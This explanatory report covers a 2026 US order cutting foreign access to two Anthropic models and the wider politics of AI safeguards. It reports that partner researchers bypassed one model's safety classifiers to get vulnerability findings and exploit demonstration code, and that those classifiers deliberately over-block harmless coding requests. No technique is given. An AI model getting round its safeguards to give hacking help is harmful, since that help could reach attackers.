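A government can order a developer to cut off law-abiding customers as well as abusive ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, after a report that researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. The controls lasted 18 days and were the first the United States had applied to the use of a running AI model.

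### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went on sale to the public. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its safeguards for Fable 5 relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. It set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

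At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence for any foreigner in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use either model. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the concern in any detail. By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

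Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its main exemption, which let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic said these were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not ease the controls on Fable. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

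Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead of Fable. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos for its other American and foreign partners.

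### What set off the order?

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks wrote on 13 June that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had got past the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he declined. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it.

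Anthropic called the finding narrow. By its account, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing that a flaw could be exploited. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. The company also disputes that it refused to help. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports Anthropic's complaint that officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

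Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the tests. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's invitation, also concluded that they showed defensive work. The government has offered much less evidence in public. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing body. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which would suggest that the government's own testers did not share its alarm for long.

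Other reports trace the order to worries about who was using Mythos. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent by Blocking* cautions that this account has only one source. According to Financial News (2026), the Washington Post cited White House officials who said Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations for early access and then extended access beyond that list.

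Wired identified one of the additions as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. Its own business in China has only seven employees, but its parent group has large Chinese interests. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's*, Anthropic removed the company as soon as the White House asked, before anyone had threatened export controls. SK Telecom's access therefore cannot explain why the government needed a worldwide order on 12 June, though the affair may have left officials less willing to trust Anthropic.

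The government and Anthropic already had little trust in each other. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. It is reasonable to suspect retaliation, but nobody has produced evidence that this was the reason for the order. The most damaging claim against the government, that it had approved Fable's launch, also rests on one person, whom Reuters describes as close to the company. In its own statement, Anthropic said only that the US government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

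### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using that power against all foreigners.

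Both powers apply only if something is being exported. When a customer in Toronto types a question to a model in Virginia, three things might count as the export, and who needs a licence depends on which one is chosen.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign engineers, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
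| Particular answers | Foreign users who obtain information needed to make or use a controlled item | The letter named no such items |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user, including those living in the United States without permanent residency | BIS had advised since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export |

A control on weights has the firmest legal basis but would have reduced the danger least. Rozenshtein points out that it would not have affected customers but would have barred some of the researchers who might have to repair the safeguards. A control on particular answers comes closer to addressing the government's concern. But a developer whose classifiers blocked those answers would not be exporting anything forbidden, so the legality of a total ban would depend on whether the safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

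The order went furthest by covering access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines how that could apply to a foreigner inside the United States. The deemed-export rule requires a "release", and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable sees an answer but not the weights, design or source code.

The government's best reply would be that a rival could use the answers for distillation, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code, the form a computer runs, to the source code that programmers wrote, yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of such laborious copying doesn't make sharing a program a controlled release, it is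 hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one. This is a good reading of the rules, but it doesn't make distillation harmless. It suggests that Congress would have to add the missing power, as the House has tried to do.

Sanctions law can reach cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, cited that exemption when it sued on 23 June. It also argued that the executive cannot use so large a power unless Congress has clearly authorised it. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which ended most of what the company wanted a court to stop.

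Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also had doubts and sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, listed in the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). One asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, as they read the law, it must complete before controlling an emerging technology. Kessler said in July that there had been no interagency review and that a private "is informed" letter did not need one. His answer may be enough for the power over military-intelligence uses, but it is less convincing for the power over emerging technologies, which is subject to the process the members asked about.

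### What defenders and allies lost

Cybersecurity specialists objected first. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. More than 80 people had signed by 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that defenders need AI to find and fix flaws faster than their adversaries can exploit them. They also feared that developers would remove useful abilities from their models to avoid the same restrictions. Moussouris warned that any fix that satisfied the government would make Fable less useful to defenders, and the new classifier's extra false alarms partly support her warning.

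Nobody has counted the flaws that went unrepaired during those 18 days. One argument against the order also weakens another: if weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, defenders could use them for the same routine work while Fable was unavailable. The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious because, according to Anthropic, it finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. American operators of critical infrastructure went without it for two weeks.

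Allied governments were in a worse position. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many of them already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, but the June exemptions covered only American organisations. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had told US national security agencies to ensure that no supplier could disable an AI system that US forces depend on. The order then made a supplier disable a system that US allies depended on.

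The leaders of the G7 met in France five days after the shutdown. Newsday (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks on giving "trusted partners" in allied countries access to the most advanced models. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, was harsher, saying that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

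Europeans wanted more AI under their own control even before the order, and the European Commission had announced plans to strengthen home-grown AI earlier that month. The order gave them new evidence for this position. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026), published three days after the shutdown, describes it as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman expects some countries to choose their own AI even if it is worse.

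How far a country can go depends on what it wants to control. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by two to three and a half each year, so almost no country can keep pace. Running someone else's open-weight model on domestic computers, under domestic law, is much more achievable.

### Did customers switch?

Competitors quickly released or promoted their own models. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it promoted as available across borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes these releases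 as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been a response, and perhaps the timing was too. But training a frontier-class model takes too long for Z.ai to have developed GLM-5.2 in response to the order, so it would have released the model anyway.

A release is also not evidence that anyone switched. The best later figures come from Ramp, an American payments company that tracks what businesses spend on AI. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, 43.5 percent of the US businesses in its data paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. An August press article, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered.

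Fable itself did less well, accounting for 11 percent of businesses' spending on Anthropic two months after its launch, and that share had stopped growing, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). Price seems a better explanation than fear of another shutdown. Fable costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 overtook it in business spending soon after coming out in late July. Customers who mainly feared another shutdown would have had little reason to move from one Anthropic model to another. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, a safeguard that it admits has hurt it somewhat with customers.

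These figures cannot show what happened abroad, because Ramp's customers are American companies and the order was aimed at foreigners. The growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter, which Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite, began months before June. A foreign bank might also keep its Anthropic contract and install an open-weight model as a backup, in which case it would not show up as a lost customer until the next shutdown. So far the announcements and political reactions are well documented, but any large movement of customers is not.

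### Was the order justified?

Officials did have a serious danger to consider. Anthropic says that only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable is the same model with safeguards added. If those safeguards had failed badly, a foreign intelligence service could have used these abilities through an ordinary account. The government could restore access after a mistaken shutdown, but it could not make a hostile state forget an attack method. A bypass that exposes something minor may also mean that a worse one exists, and officials had little time to find out. Amodei himself had argued that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. Within three weeks, the order had helped produce a tighter safeguard and a promise from Anthropic to give the government more access to models before release.

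The main problem with this defence is that a weakness in Fable's safeguards would be just as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Minsk, yet the order let Americans keep using the model unchanged. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, adds that the order did not stop Americans from passing Fable's answers to foreigners. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, foreigners could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, which American export controls cannot withdraw.

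The order was also hard to reconcile with the rest of American policy. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's export programme, called it "baffling" that Washington would loosen chip controls on China while cutting off its allies' access to a model. Developers of comparable models faced no licence requirement, and the government published no standard they could meet to avoid one.

On the public evidence, the order did more harm than good. It led to a better defence against one bypass technique, but other models could already reproduce that technique's results. It also interrupted exports worldwide and gave allies a concrete reason to distrust American suppliers. Secret evidence of a worse bypass could change this judgment, and the four House members offered to hear such evidence in a classified meeting.

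Safeguards also helped make exports possible. Anthropic could sell Fable worldwide only because it had safeguards that Mythos lacked, and Fable went back on sale after Anthropic strengthened them. Much of the damage to trust came from the government acting without warning, published criteria or an exception for allies.

### Proposals for a proportionate procedure

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes that Congress create an independent agency to review frontier models, and give the government a narrow emergency power to act on its findings. The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

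| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow bypass | Repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and fuller records |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | Emergency order and classified review |

Anthropic's account of what happened in June belongs in the first row, while Sacks's belongs in the third or fourth. A scale of remedies is therefore only useful if somebody trustworthy can establish the facts quickly. Rasser would allow 72 hours for an emergency review, followed by a temporary order if necessary. The agency would then have to publish written reasons within 30 days, or the order would lapse.

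Three days is very little time to test a frontier model from scratch. Rasser answers that the agency would already have tested the model before release, so it would only need to check one specific claim against those results. That is plausible for a finding like Amazon's, which Anthropic says it could reproduce on other models. But the agency would still need far more people than CAISI has. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

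Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating how severe a bypass is. It would score how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first of these. The scale would give officials and companies a shared vocabulary, but the companies have an interest in low scores, so the government should do its own scoring.

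Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change that needs no new agency. BIS could publish a temporary entry on the control list stating which technical abilities make a model subject to export controls. Every developer could then see the threshold, and officials would find it harder to single out a company they disliked. But the entry would not settle whether remote access is an export, and a threshold based on ability alone would not account for the quality of a model's safeguards.

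Rasser proposes that allied governments recognise one another's security evaluations, so that developers need not repeat the same tests in every country. This would also give allied officials a better view of the models they rely on, but it would not guarantee that those models remain available, as Macron had asked. Kessler offered no such guarantee in July, when he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

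## Which AI safeguards have governments dropped, and which have they brought back?

President Trump revoked the main federal rules on frontier models less than seventeen months before the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos. European governments also narrowed, postponed or withdrew safeguards in that period. Some of these measures are permanently gone. The US government has resumed oversight but has not published the rules.

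### The American reporting duties of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to release a model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

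Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, after campaigning against it as a "dangerous" obstacle to innovation. BIS had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. For sixteen months after the revocation, no general federal duty replaced the order, although the government kept some voluntary testing agreements with developers.

### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The U.S. institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not make the testing public.

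Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had too long been used "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The center was renamed CAISSI after Trump told agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

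Both institutes still test models, as their joint assessment of Kimi K3 showed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the American institute's remit, which covers "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The remit also includes assessing foreign models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. That last task is hard to reconcile with testing, because a foreign buyer wants an impartial judgement of an American model. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised further concerns about its independence.

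### What Europe postponed, withdrew and kept

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. Existing laws on privacy, discrimination and product safety apply in the meantime.

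The Commission entirely abandoned a second measure, the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022, which would have helped people sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised law on defective products fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, but it does not help people whom an algorithm unfairly rejects for a job.

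The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models and has begun to enforce them. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, must test for serious risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The rules cover foreign companies that sell in Europe, including American developers that no longer have to report their safety tests to the US government under the 2023 order.

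### The attempt to override state laws

With few federal rules in place, American states wrote their own. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

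Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result with an executive order on 11 December 2025, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Baker Botts' *March 2026* explains that the order directs agencies to challenge state laws in court, issue guidance and attach conditions to federal funding, but does not itself cancel any state law. The Commerce Department also had to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* described Colorado and California as the most likely targets. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

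Congress could replace state laws with a federal one, and members have proposed several ways to regulate frontier models:

- **The Great American AI Act**, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would set federal rules on transparency and security testing while temporarily overriding certain state laws. The draft, published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, refers to a model's expected benefits as well as its catastrophic risks.
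- **The AI Civil Rights Act** would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment.
- **The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act** are early attempts to set rules for frontier models and for restricting them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, wants any such restriction to come with disclosure and review by a court.

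If a challenge to a state's frontier AI law succeeded before Congress passed one of these bills, no federal rule would replace the state's.

### Military use

The military dispute is over whether the company that makes a model or the government that buys it sets the limits on its use. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop these limits, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that this effectively barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems around the same time.

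The courts have not settled the matter. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the Pentagon's action in a preliminary ruling. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the judge considered the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it heard Anthropic's challenge. The Center for American Progress described the fight as still under way in August. These early rulings concern how the government punished Anthropic and leave open how far a supplier may restrict the military's use of its product.

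On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for depending on single suppliers. It bars suppliers from disabling AI systems that US forces depend on, or materially changing them without the government's knowledge and approval. Anthropic, for example, would probably need the Pentagon's consent to add a stricter classifier to a model in military use. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year.

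The memorandum replaced both the one President Biden signed in October 2024 and its guidance, which included a public list of forbidden uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The new memorandum forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but in much more general terms. It leaves the details to a governance policy, a revised directive on autonomous weapons and a classified annex, all due within 90 days.

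Critics disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because both presidents held human commanders responsible for how they use AI. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

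The memorandum keeps testing as a safeguard. It orders intelligence and defence agencies to develop standard methods for testing AI, and requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), observes that this moves testing inside the agencies, whereas Biden had sent frontier models to civilian testers at NIST. The government has therefore kept many of its own checks while weakening those that a supplier could impose. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the checks work, since some of the rules are secret.

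### Executive Order 14409

Civilian oversight returned because of Anthropic's Mythos model. After the company revealed the model's hacking abilities in April 2026, officials who had opposed regulation began drafting rules. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a draft, leaked in May, that gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model before release. Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry and from his former adviser David Sacks. On 2 June he signed a version that allowed 30 days.

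The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in three steps:

1. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
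3. The government and the developer choose which partners get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

| | Order of 2023 | Order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a published computing threshold | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Developer's duty | Report training, security and test results | None; taking part is voluntary |
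| Dangers in view | Weapons, hacking and loss of human control | Hacking |
| Who tests | Mainly the developer | The government, on its own benchmark |
| Legal basis for the duty | Defense Production Act | No specific statute |

The new order's one real advantage is that it tests what a model can do, which indicates danger better than a crude measure like computing power. For this reason, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the benchmark "a sturdier foundation for model review" than the 2023 order. But the benchmark would miss a model that helped someone make a pathogen but wasn't good at hacking.

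It is also unclear when a review ends. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the 30 days run until release to trusted partners, not to the public, and that the order sets no time limit on the partners' exclusive access. The order also does not define a trusted partner. The Brennan Center asks what would happen if officials and a developer still disagreed on day 30. It doubts the agencies can do the work, because the administration has cut the staff of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, by a third. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing funds and that a store of sensitive details about frontier models would attract hackers.

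### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for carrying out these steps, and the White House said they had met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

Some developers got a preview of the framework, but Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that it largely left out open-source developers, who may therefore have to prepare for a review whose terms their biggest competitors already know. On 9 September, a coalition from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents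 and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published in early November.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret. Otherwise, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry officials most. Secrecy is much harder to justify for deadlines, the grounds for choosing partners or the means of challenging a decision.

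In the meantime, the heads of leading AI companies made more voluntary promises in an accord signed at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to stop their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump compared the accord to a constitution, while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders include the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's technology chief, and they report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

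### Is the voluntary review a licence in practice?

The 2026 order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval before release. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to require licences for Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad one.

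The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two cases as proof that the order created an involuntary system of prior approval. The Center for American Progress, from the other side of politics, agrees, arguing that a request stops being voluntary once a company has seen what happened to a competitor. It also fears favouritism, since officials could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's without giving reasons.

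Just Security is more cautious about the law, arguing that the order names no statute that would let the government require approval and that courts would probably block an attempt to do so. The threat of export controls therefore matters more, because the administration could use them to restrict a model without relying on the order. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. It sells to the government, and a company in a strong position may welcome a process that smaller rivals find harder to enter.

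"Licensing in practice" fairly describes the power the administration has shown it can use over the largest American developers. It is less accurate as a description of routine practice, since these two cases came before the framework was finished and the restrictions lasted only 18 and 12 days. The system also lacks much of what makes ordinary licensing tolerable for companies. Chip licence applicants can at least read the rule and the review policy, and apply. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approval of models an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

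### China's filing and assessment rules

China has required approval more openly and for longer. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. Under a published technical standard, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers should be acceptable. Companies have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

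These rules protect the state as well as users. The standard covers discrimination, privacy and political content, and officials can delay a service regardless of its score. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that favours limited government, warns that American reviews could also come to protect the state if officials used their control over a release to demand changes in what a model may say. There is no public evidence that they have done so. A published framework would make such a demand easier to detect.

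China's filing rules do not apply to services offered only to foreigners. A Brazilian company that downloads Qwen gets little protection from them, though the model may still be censored. The export rules Beijing proposed in October would add a separate check on the most powerful models.

### What can exporters and buyers predict?

Governments have more often delayed these safeguards or narrowed their scope than dropped them outright. The US government has also replaced a public rule with official discretion.

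| Measure | Does "abandoned" fit? | What a company can know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting duties of 2023 | Yes, for the duties themselves | That it need not file the old reports |
| US review of frontier models | No, it returned as discretion | Little about thresholds or timing |
| Safety institutes | No, they test a narrower set of risks | The remit, but not every agreement |
| EU high-risk duties | No, postponed | The new starting dates |
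| EU liability proposal | Yes, with a partial substitute | The new product liability rules |
| US state laws | No, the federal government is contesting them | The text, but not whether courts will uphold it |
| Limits on US military use | Partly, for limits set by suppliers | The general policy, but not the classified annex |

The European delay frustrated companies that had already paid to comply, but they can plan around a date. By contrast, a German bank that wants to build a product on the next American model cannot find out whether it will count as a covered model, how long partners will have exclusive access, or whether a foreign bank can be a partner. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

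Developers have this problem too, because they cannot promise foreign customers a delivery date that depends on an unpublished review. The old reporting duties did not create this risk, since a company could file its report and still release its model. RANE thinks the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A short security review need not have that effect if buyers know when it will end and what could lead it to stop a sale.

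## Does dropping model safeguards help a country win an AI race?

Testing a model, filtering its answers and submitting it for review take time that its developer could spend building a better one. A rival that doesn't wait can use that time to catch up. The first country to build AI that can decide a war, or take over AI research, may then set the terms for everyone else, including on safety. By this reasoning, a government should drop safeguards now and restore them once it has won the race. This was roughly White House policy until the spring of 2026, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes as rapid innovation without guardrails to try to beat China.

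The most persuasive version of the argument is that speed is a safety measure. If advanced AI is dangerous, it matters a great deal that a democracy builds it before an authoritarian state does. Researchers may also need the most capable models to learn how to control them. Safety discoveries spread freely, so a country that slows down to make them loses time on work that also benefits its rivals.

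Some prominent supporters of speed have since changed their minds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In September 2026 he called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, write that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea, and that critics warned government intervention could protect the incumbents' profits.

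Abiri, a law professor in China, gives the fullest reply to the case for speed in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, but rejects the three assumptions that he says must all hold for deregulation to make the winner more secure: that a lead gained through speed lasts, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

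### Do leads last?

Abiri's main evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

These figures are old, and they probably understated the gap, because when two models both score near the top of a test, their scores can't differ much. More recent estimates put the best Chinese models three to ten months behind, depending on the benchmark. The gap can be much wider on a particular task, as it was when Kimi K3 failed to take over a browser.

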